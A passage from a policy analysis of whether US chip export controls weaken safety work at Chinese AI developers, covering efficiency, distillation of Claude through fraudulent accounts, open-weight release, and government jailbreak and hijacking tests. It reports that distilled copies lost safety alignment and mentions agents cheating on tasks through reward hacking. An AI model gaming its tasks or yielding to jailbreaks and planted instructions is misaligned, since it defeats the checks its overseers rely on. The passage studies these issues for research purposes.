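*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for induced innovation. It found that after the 2022 controls, China's research put relatively more emphasis on compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them by retraining only a few parameters. But ChatGPT appeared a month after the first controls and changed what AI researchers everywhere worked on. Comparing China with the United States removes part of that effect, though probably not all of it, and the study presents its findings as associations.

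Two RAND researchers, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, reject the idea that the controls backfired by making Chinese companies more efficient. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), they offer several other explanations for DeepSeek's success:

- Efficiency was improving anyway. Over 12 years, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months.
- DeepSeek had a stockpile. It acquired a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls.
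- The first rules had a loophole. The H800 matched the performance of the banned H100, and the United States took until October 2023 to ban it as well. The H20, the chip DeepSeek would otherwise have had to use, has 6.7 times less computing performance.

Compute scarcity can prompt discoveries, but it can also prevent them by limiting experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the chip embargo is the company's main constraint.

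They also argue, less convincingly, that small start-ups would lead the field if less compute led to better innovation. The theory of induced innovation predicts only that researchers facing a shortage will work on different problems, and they may still make less progress overall.

The origins of DeepSeek's methods mostly support Lin and Heim. The technical report cites mixture-of-experts research from 2017 and 2021, before the controls, and Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training. DeepSeek's engineers present efficiency as a way for small teams to compete with companies that own tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that approach would help a start-up short of money in any country. The clearest effect of the controls is the limit on how many machines each token can use, because it compensates for a data-transfer speed that Nvidia reduced to comply with the rules.

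Loopholes and better software can both help explain Chinese developers' progress under chip controls. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) found that major Chinese companies were still getting controlled chips while others trained advanced models on weaker, permitted ones. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, a senior US official said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest.

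Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Efficiency gains prompted by the controls could explain this, but so could loopholes or general progress. Comparing Chinese laboratories that lost a lot of compute with others that lost little would better test whether the controls led to efficiency gains.

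### Delays at Moonshot and Z.AI

Such a comparison may be possible in late 2026, because the November rule on rented chips affects Chinese laboratories unequally. Moonshot trains its Kimi models on chips it rents abroad. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to Kimi K3. Z.AI, by contrast, has begun using its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

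Unnamed sources told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. That would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that the company is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

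Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but later hoped to finish it by the end of the year. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the new rule could push that into 2027. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can hardly explain the first delay, which one source blamed partly on US companies' better safeguards against distillation.

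In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If so, Z.AI used greater efficiency to make up for some of the capability it had lost to the delay.

The reported delays count against the claim that Chinese developers have learned to do without US chips, but they are forecasts from people who may want to influence the rules. A delay also doesn't mean a model will get more testing. When a shortage of compute holds up training, testers have no finished model to work on, so a release can come months late with no extra time for safety.

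### Where the saved compute goes

A developer that needs less compute for capability could use the savings for safety, but DeepSeek's reports describe them mainly as a way to build and do more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduces a model that, for texts of a million tokens, needs 27 percent of the compute per token and 10 percent of the attention memory that its predecessor V3.2 needed. The report presents this as making longer tasks and longer reasoning practical. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later, cheaper model as a starting point for "continued scaling efforts".

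The training runs have grown too. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, while the larger V4 model has 49 billion and was trained on 33 trillion. By that measure, V4 took about three times as much compute to train.

In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model of a shared compute budget, efficiency gains that restore a restricted developer's performance can make a disaster more likely. In the earlier example, halving a developer's compute improved its odds of avoiding a disaster from 9:1 to 10.7:1 when safety got much harder with performance (θ = 1.5), because its system was weaker. If the developer then recovers all its lost performance through more efficient methods, its system is as hard to make safe as before, but it has only half as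 much compute for safety. The odds fall to 6.4:1, whatever the value of θ, and return to 9:1 only if the developer also learns to get the same safety from half the compute.

Some efficiency gains do help safety work. If a long conversation takes a quarter of the compute it used to, so does a test made up of long conversations. But safety work may use too little compute for the savings to matter much. Post-training, the stage in which DeepSeek aligned V3 with human preferences, took 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million chip-hours of training, or about 0.2 percent. That figure excludes trial runs and safety tests, but it suggests that DeepSeek could have doubled this stage with almost no extra compute, with or without chip controls.

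Efficiency gains also let people outside laboratories run capable models. Zhao and colleagues note that a server costing about $10,000 can run the full V3 model at nearly 20 tokens a second. The risk of misuse may depend more on whether anyone can run a model cheaply than on how its developer divided its chips.

Developers with plenty of chips make the same kinds of efficiency gains. Lin and Heim point to the small, cheap models that US companies sell, and a company with more chips can use each new method to train a larger model. Scarcity may have made Chinese developers look harder for these gains, but it probably doesn't explain why they used them to make their models more capable, since competition gives every developer a reason to do that.

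### Copying abilities through distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It saves compute because the stronger model does part of the computation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

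The reported numbers then rose sharply. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's September accusations. They included more than 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, and more than 23 million linked to Moonshot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving its strongest class of models. All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused labs and supports chip controls, but OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts on their own models.

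US companies responded by making their models harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed the company's work and that it had begun distilling Google and Meta models instead.

Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It offers no measurements, but other researchers have tested the idea on small models. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tried to make models safer by training them on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) tried to copy a medical model using only its answers, then ran a test with 50 harmful medical requests. The table shows how often harmful prompts got an unsafe answer. The medical study used a different test,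 so its figures can't be compared with the others.

| Copying model | Before distillation | After distillation | Model it copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3 8B (medical) | 46% | 86% | 66% |

In all three cases, the copy was less safe than both the model it learned from and its own earlier version. *DART* (2026) reports that a model picked up its teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation even on harmless tasks made several model families more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that the format of the training prompts worsened this effect.

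These results don't show that Moonshot's or Alibaba's models are unsafe. The copying models were small, and a commercial developer can add safety training after distillation. Some of the damage may also come from retraining a finished model, regardless of who wrote the answers.

A developer can also copy safeguards on purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) made a teacher model that refused nearly every request, including harmless ones, and trained other models on it. Those models learned the teacher's safety behaviour without refusing harmless requests.

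What a copy inherits therefore depends partly on what its developer asks for. By Anthropic's account, the three companies it accused in February wanted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also used distillation to restrict its model's behaviour, by having Claude write answers to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors. Anthropic did not list Claude's refusal of dangerous requests among the targets.

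Distillation would be attractive even without chip controls, because copying an ability takes fewer resources than discovering it. US laboratories regularly distil their own models to make smaller versions, and DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning into V3. A developer that is behind also has reason to distil a rival's model against the rival's terms, and a shortage of chips makes doing so more valuable. Just Security describes this as a software-based way of adapting to chip controls. But Anthropic points out that distillation on this scale itself requires advanced chips, so tighter controls could increase the incentive to copy while reducing how much a developer can copy.

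### Publishing the weights

A company that publishes a model's weights can gain users without supplying the compute, because the users run the model on their own chips. This suits a developer that has good researchers but little compute. Z.AI earned 73.7 percent of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' infrastructure, according to *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026).

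Chinese developers released many more open-weight models after 2022. Jin and colleagues report that Alibaba released more than 100 such models in one family in 2024, and that Z.AI and Moonshot moved towards more open strategies. They also counted forks, which are copies of a shared software project that programmers make so they can work on it themselves. Around major US policy events, the average Chinese project gained an extra 0.143 forks a week, or about one every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 for US projects. The difference was largest around export controls.

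Forks show what programmers found useful, though, and a company may have other reasons to publish its weights. Jin and colleagues note that both governments had encouraged open-source AI before the controls. Meta published its Llama models even though it had no shortage of chips, and Nvidia and other US companies now argue that the United States needs widely used open models of its own. Companies that are behind also often release models openly so that customers will try them. Chip scarcity probably strengthened the trend toward open release in China rather than starting it.

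The safety risk is the same whatever the motive. The developer can't recall the copies, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards or make it more capable. Jin and colleagues found that in every size class, the best versions retrained by users repeatedly matched or beat the official release on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models. A developer's safety tests may therefore miss abilities that users add later.

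One safety advantage of open release is that outsiders can test the model without the developer's permission. Epoch AI could measure how well GLM 5.3 broke into web browsers because Z.AI had published the model. But these tests come after the release, so they can warn people about the model but can't stop anyone from using it.

### Chinese chips and smuggled chips

Chinese chips have so far replaced Nvidia's mainly for running models. Wu and colleagues conclude from the job postings that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to serve customers but rarely for the first and largest stage of training. Z.AI trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips, but at 16 billion parameters it is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) examines how well a Huawei system suits DeepSeek's models, which DeepSeek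 ran on Nvidia H800s.

Chinese developers may come to rely more on domestic substitutes for restricted chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) says Chinese memory-chip makers are rapidly catching up with US and Korean ones, and argues that export controls have seldom stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest restrictions to reduce access in the short term and give Beijing another reason to develop its own chips.

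Chip controls may affect safety mainly by making Chinese AI development harder for outsiders to monitor. Washington can demand sales records from a US supplier but not from Huawei, and neither Washington nor Beijing gets such records for smuggled chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls can't by themselves verify how a buyer uses a chip or detect that it has gone to another country. Just Security reports that Chinese laboratories have physically carried training data to computing clusters in Southeast Asia. Such arrangements make it harder to notice a large training run, and even harder to ask what tests followed it.

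China began releasing less information about its supercomputers before the 2022 controls, after earlier announcements had drawn US action, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The controls may have given owners more reason to hide their systems, especially those containing smuggled chips. But the effect on outside knowledge was limited. The study's database covered 10 to 20 percent of China's computing performance throughout, and the number of Chinese systems added to it fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024.

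US developers also keep details of their computing clusters private, but for commercial reasons. A Chinese laboratory that uses smuggled chips has another reason to keep out safety inspectors, who might find out where its compute comes from. Unlike efficiency, distillation and open release, this reason for secrecy exists only because of chip controls, and it doesn't apply to a laboratory that trains on legally bought or Chinese-made chips.

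## Safety work and test results at Chinese developers short of compute

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, several Chinese participants argued that US chip controls make AI less safe. They said that laboratories short of compute have less available for testing and are more likely to cut corners, and that the United States would let them have more chips if safety were a real priority. The argument appears in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of notes by four analysts for the Asia Society, a US institute.

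The people who made this argument had something to gain from it. At the conference, the Chinese side's most frequent request was that the US remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Graylin also found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of obeying government rules, not as their own research priority. If that is right, a laboratory with more chips might not do more testing.

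### Where Alibaba's compute goes

In January 2026 Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that US laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). That range is well above the estimates by Epoch AI and Parrack. Lin said Alibaba was "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", which took most of its compute and left little for long-term, risky research.

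Lin was talking about competing with OpenAI, not about safety. But much safety research is also long-term work with no immediate product, so the same shortage of compute probably limits it.

Lin's account also implies that Alibaba has some choice over how much compute goes to safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers use 90 percent of its compute and research uses 10 percent. Moving one percentage point from customers to safety would slow the service by about a ninetieth, but would equal a tenth of the compute used for research. Graylin reports that Chinese companies earn little at home from running their models, except in video generation, so some of the compute serving customers probably brings in market share rather than profit. Such a company can do more safety work if it is willing to lose a few users.

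### What testing costs in chips and money

The Astral Codex Ten post cited earlier estimates that testing would add about 0.1 percent to a large US company's cost of training a future model. People who work at AI laboratories suggested 1 percent instead, to allow for complexity, staff and delay. The post guesses that outside audits and a way to verify the location of chips might add another 1 percent.

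These percentages assume a training budget of at least $25 billion. The cost of testing depends more on how many dangers a developer looks for than on how much it spent on training, so testing takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. The assumed $25 million for testing is more than four times the cost of DeepSeek's final training run for V3. It is also almost a quarter of the $105 million that Z.AI earned in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. But Z.AI listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and by July its market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion, so it could easily have raised the money by then.

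Chips are an even smaller obstacle. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network ten times, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt, or a billion in all. DeepSeek trained V4 on 33 trillion tokens, and training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running the finished model. Running the whole test on a model like V4 would therefore take about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train it.

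A thousand tests of that size would use about 1 percent of a developer's training compute. The actual amount could be several times higher, because long sessions need more computation per token and chips work less efficiently when they generate text. Even if each test needed ten times as much compute, a hundred tests would use about 1 percent.

A developer can also leave testing to others. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own rented servers, at no cost to Z.AI. Within China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. These institutions lack access to unreleased models. Paul Triolo, another of the Asia Society's analysts, found little public evidence that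 the Shanghai laboratory has legal power to demand such access from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

### Time, staff and safety research

Testing before release takes time, which is scarce when rivals release new models every few months. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model came out, and Z.AI released the next version, GLM-5.3, 59 days after GLM-5.2. If Z.AI had run the same tests before release and paused all other work, the tests would have taken up more than a third of the time between the two versions. The British and American testers published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its release, but they ran only a few selected tests.

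The pressure to hurry comes largely from other companies. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, an account of nine days of company visits in May 2026, describes commercial competition pushing laboratories to release AI agents as quickly as possible. Extra chips would speed up some tests but would not remove that competition.

Chip controls may affect staff more directly. Engineers at Chinese laboratories spend time adapting models to Chinese chips, which Graylin counts as one of the main burdens of the controls. Some of these engineers could otherwise work on safeguards or tests. A chip shortage could therefore reduce safety even at a laboratory with enough compute for every test it wants to run. Nobody has published figures on how many hours the adaptation takes or what the engineers would otherwise do.

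Unlike testing, safety research often requires training a model as well as running it. To find out which training method makes a model deceptive, for example, researchers may have to train several versions of it. Triolo notes that thorough evaluation also requires saved copies from different stages of training and data on what happens inside the model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner showed that agents can correct known faults in small models for a few dollars an hour. But experiments on the largest models need the same chips as the developer's next product.

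Technicians at Moonshot told visitors that they saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence because the company was short of compute. But they also called AI safety research "overrated", and one worried more about jobs than about human extinction. Lingua Sinica found that every laboratory on the trip left such problems for later, including those with plenty of compute.

If a shortage of chips were the main reason for this lack of interest in safety research, laboratories with more chips should have been more interested. The visitors met only a few people at each company, and those people were trying to make a good impression. But a technician trying to impress foreigners would have been unlikely to call safety research overrated, so the remark is probably sincere.

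The same technicians do work on dangers that affect their products. One developer's main problem was stopping an agent from hacking websites, and the team had written its own safety framework, based partly on METR's work. Chinese laboratories seem to find the staff and chips to address faults that would soon embarrass them, but not dangers they consider remote.

### Policies that need no chips

Publishing a safety policy takes almost no compute, so checking whether a developer has one helps show whether its priorities, rather than a shortage of compute, limit its safety work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, which set out what a developer will test for and what protections it will add as its models become more capable. The number had more than doubled within a year. By June 2026 Z.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had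 none, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of ratings by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. The index also recommends that all three establish and publicise a whistleblowing policy.

The institute sent nine developers a 35-question survey. Z.AI replied, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. A lack of chips can't explain that. The French company Mistral and xAI did not reply either.

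Chinese companies have signed more safety commitments than they have carried out. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments modelled on those that developers from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul that year. DeepSeek did not sign a slightly longer version released at the 2025 conference in Shanghai. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written later that year, found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Compliance was also uneven in other countries.

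Developers' own reports on their models show a similar choice. Z.AI published coding results for GLM-5.2, but CAISI found that it reported nothing on the model's hacking abilities, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards against misuse. Running a coding benchmark also takes chips, so Z.AI had some compute for evaluation and chose which results to publish. It may have run safety tests without publishing the results. According to the index, though, Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their users' or developers' intentions.

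Evidence on safety staff is thin. Alibaba divides the work between its Qwen team and its security team. *AI Safety in China*, from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported in October that ByteDance had set up a safety department in 2026. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap newsletter, August 2026) described Z.AI as making a "billion-dollar" bet on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. That would be almost ten times Z.AI's 2025 revenue. If the company spends anything like that amount, it will show that a developer short of chips can still prioritise safety research that needs them.

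Chinese safety research as a whole has grown quickly under chip controls. Concordia AI's database records a couple of papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, notes from a podcast host's visit. The compute shortage did not stop this work, though the number of papers might have grown faster with more compute. The count also doesn't separate universities from companies, or small experiments from large ones.

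### Comparison with Western laggards

The US companies Meta and xAI trail the leaders but face no restrictions on buying chips. Mistral can also buy them freely, though it has less money. If chip controls were the main reason for poor safety practices, these three companies should have clearly better practices than Chinese developers.

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored between 2.0 and 2.7. The table shows the other six.

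| Developer | Overall score | Grade in December 2025 and July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D, then D+ | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.AI (China) | 0.88 | D, then D- | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba (China) | 0.87 | D- both times | F | C- | D- |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D, then F | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | D, then F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | New, F | F | F | F |

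The three Chinese developers average 0.74, almost the same as the three Western ones at 0.77. The three leaders average 2.3, about three times as high. In this group, the companies that are behind have worse safety practices, whether or not they can buy all the chips they want. This fits the race models in which laggards cut corners on safety, but it could equally mean that careless companies are also worse at building AI. Meta and xAI differ so much from each other that any average of three companies depends heavily on which ones are included.

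The separate grades offer some support for the claim made in Shanghai. All three Chinese developers got an F for risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities and takes compute, while Meta and xAI did slightly better. But two of the three also got an F for governance, which takes almost no compute. On current harms, which includes several benchmark tests of the models, all three matched or beat every Western laggard.

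xAI is the clearest case of a company with many chips and little safety work. It trained on about 50 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. Yet the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and no procedure linking the results of its tests to decisions about release. At Mistral they found leaders who played down the most serious risks.

Having the most chips doesn't protect the leading developers from competitive pressure. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, in some cases because of what competitors might do.

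The ratings depend mostly on what companies make public, so a developer that tests carefully but publishes nothing scores badly. This probably hurts Chinese companies more, because US and European companies publish documents voluntarily, while Chinese companies report to regulators. To correct for this, the institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese rules. It concluded that the scores for Z.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek mainly reflected those rules, not the companies' own initiative.

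### Government tests of Chinese models

Direct tests can measure a model's safeguards even when its developer hasn't published its safety policies. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from US companies. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the US models to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider.

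GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested in mid-2026, did better in several ways:

- It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known ways around its safeguards.
- None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked against it. It also withstood attacks designed specially for it longer than other Chinese models did, though not as long as US ones.
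- It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than US models.
- It never refused any of ten longer tasks that involved developing working attacks on software.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was more capable than GLM-5.2. It scored 32 percent on a benchmark of attacks on software, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. In the simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The best US models reached step 28.5 on average. According to UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards also did not prevent it from attempting any of these attacks. Moonshot later published the model's weights and a technical report, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

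CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also issues the chip controls, and the commerce secretary used the DeepSeek results to declare that "American AI dominates". CAISI's figures still deserve some trust, because anyone can download the Chinese models and repeat the tests, and British testers helped test Kimi K3.

A bigger problem with using the results to compare developers' care is that the models were tested under different conditions. In the safeguard tests of mid-2026, CAISI ran the US models with the filters their companies use in the public versions. It ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, without any filters that Z.AI may add to its online service. Part of the gap therefore comes from open release, which UK AISI says rules out many of the protections available to a company that keeps its model's weights private.

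The tests also don't show why a safeguard is weak. A developer might lack the compute to train a better one, or might never have tried. GLM-5.2's uneven record offers a clue. Refusing a dangerous question in conversation and refusing it in a long software task both depend on safety training, and Z.AI seems to have trained for the first but not the second. That looks more like a gap in what its engineers worked on than a general lack of chips.

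### Changes over time in risk scores

Concordia AI's monitoring platform repeatedly tests models from China and abroad, so it can show trends. It gives each model separate risk indexes for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of human control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that over a year the highest index on record rose 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control.

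Scores for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas, while those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early and then declined. Chip controls were in force throughout, so whatever caused the peak, the Chinese developers lowered their scores without free access to chips.

In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control was not. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change in the tests may explain some of the rise.

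The split reported in May matches what the visitors heard at Chinese laboratories, where staff worked on misuse and current faults and left loss of control for later. But the platform also covers US models, and restrictions on Chinese models can't have caused a trend across all models.

### Chinese developers with more and fewer chips

Comparing Chinese companies with each other holds the law and much of the business environment constant. Alibaba can spend far more on AI than Z.AI can, yet their overall safety scores are 0.87 and 0.88. Moonshot has allegedly used Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, while Z.AI has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips that Chinese engineers described to Graylin as weaker than Nvidia's H100. The published tests show no sign that Moonshot's Kimi K3 refuses more than GLM-5.2, as it should if better chips led to better safeguards.

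These comparisons are weak on their own. Alibaba also has far more customers, and according to Lin, serving them uses most of its compute, so it may have no more left for research than a start-up does. No Chinese developer publishes its total stock of chips. The experts did not rate Moonshot, and the government testers ran different sets of tests on the two models.

### The same developer before and after a change

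A rule change that suddenly gave a developer many more chips, or took many away, would provide better evidence. The best opportunity so far came in December 2025, when US President Donald Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. In May 2026, The Next Web reported, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each. A full order would have given Alibaba, one of those companies, almost as much computing power as Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia. But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found that no H200s had reportedly reached China since the announcement, because the Chinese Communist Party restricted purchases. Researchers therefore have no case in which to study whether more chips lead to more testing.

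The start of the controls in October 2022 is also a poor baseline. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, and its founder began hiring language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular. Few developers anywhere had a safety framework when the controls began, so there is no earlier standard against which to measure a decline at a Chinese company.

The Future of Life Institute gave Z.AI and DeepSeek lower grades in July 2026 than in December 2025, but their access to chips did not clearly change in those months. xAI's grade fell as far as DeepSeek's, and the institute had also added two indicators and a new expert. Z.AI and xAI had both shared more information in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) than in the previous edition, so a company's record can worsen soon after it improves.

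One company, Z.AI, changed its behaviour while its chips remained scarce. It published the weights of GLM-5.2 when it released the model in June 2026. When it launched GLM-5.3 in August, it held back the weights and published them later, according to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI. Z.AI also restricted the most sensitive hacking features to approved security partners and added safeguards against malicious requests. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to the best of his knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

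In October Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had curbed the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks, three months after the government tests. That month Concordia also described how DeepSeek was trying to stop agents from cheating on their tasks, a fault known as reward hacking.

None of these companies had gained a large new supply of chips, but their models could now do serious damage and were attracting more attention. Z.AI's caution had limits, since anyone can now download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards. A company that delays a release also gives up weeks of publicity and use by outside programmers, rather than compute.

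### Other explanations for weak safety work

Chinese law directs safety work towards political content. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026), a researcher at CNAS, explains that public AI services must pass a security assessment before launch and that their output must "reflect socialist core values". Remler sees these rules as a tool for political control, not for safety in the Western sense.

Moonshot's shortage of chips did not prevent it from shaping its model's answers as the Chinese state demands. In late 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, the language that Chinese regulators care about most, but only 7 percent in English. Its answers in Chinese were among the most censored of any Chinese model that CAISI had tested. Since Moonshot could shape its model's answers in this way, the shortage is less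 likely to explain why Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks.

Regulation could also improve safety in the wider sense if regulators asked for it. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. Companies that treat safety as a matter of compliance would probably start testing for these risks once a rule required it, regardless of how many chips they had.

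The companies' youth does not fully explain their lower safety scores. New companies have fewer specialists and fewer written procedures, and DeepSeek is among the youngest. But Z.AI, founded in 2019, is older than Anthropic, which has the highest safety score.

Timing matters more, because Chinese developers usually reach dangerous capabilities later than US ones and so would need strong safeguards later too. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best US models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking abilities to be similar to those of a US model released four months earlier. Z.AI used a staged release for its next model, which fits the idea that companies act when they see a danger in their own products.

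Chip controls contribute to this delay. By delaying the abilities that call for safeguards, they may also delay the safeguards, which does no harm if the two arrive together. Abilities and safeguards do not always seem to arrive together, since Kimi K3 could already complete a simulated attack when Moonshot released it. The delay also does not justify the missing frameworks, because frameworks are meant to prepare for dangers that have not yet arrived.

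The evidence suggests that how much testing Chinese developers do depends more on their priorities, competition and regulators' demands than on compute. The shortage more plausibly explains a lack of ambitious safety research, because the experiments need a lot of compute and engineers are busy adapting models to weaker chips. The only evidence for this explanation, however, is what people in the industry have said.

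### What nobody has measured

No public dataset shows what share of its compute any Chinese developer uses for safety work, or how that share changed after a new US rule. None shows how many people work on safety at each company, or how many days pass between the end of training and a model's release. No Chinese laboratory has published an example of a safety test that it planned and then cancelled for lack of chips. Such an example would support the argument made in Shanghai better than testimony does.

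The November 2026 rule on rented chips should hurt Moonshot more than Z.AI, so it may finally provide a comparison. Researchers could repeat the July tests on Kimi K4 and the next large GLM model, and check what each company reports about its own testing.

If Moonshot's safeguards fell behind Z.AI's after years without a clear difference, a loss of compute would be a plausible cause. But Moonshot would also be under more pressure to release its delayed model quickly, and the tests could not separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of having fewer chips. Only Moonshot's own figures on the compute, staff and days it devoted to safety for each model could separate them. Earlier Kimi models provide little basis for comparison, because CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for capability and censorship but not for safeguards against misuse.

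## Chip controls and safety cooperation between the United States and China

Chip controls could also affect safety by making China's leaders more hostile to the United States. They might then refuse to share warnings about dangerous models, agree on common tests or consider slowing AI development together. The two governments have discussed AI safety several times since 2023, sometimes within days of a new US rule, so the timing of these talks offers a rough test of whether the controls discourage cooperation.

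### The dates of controls and talks

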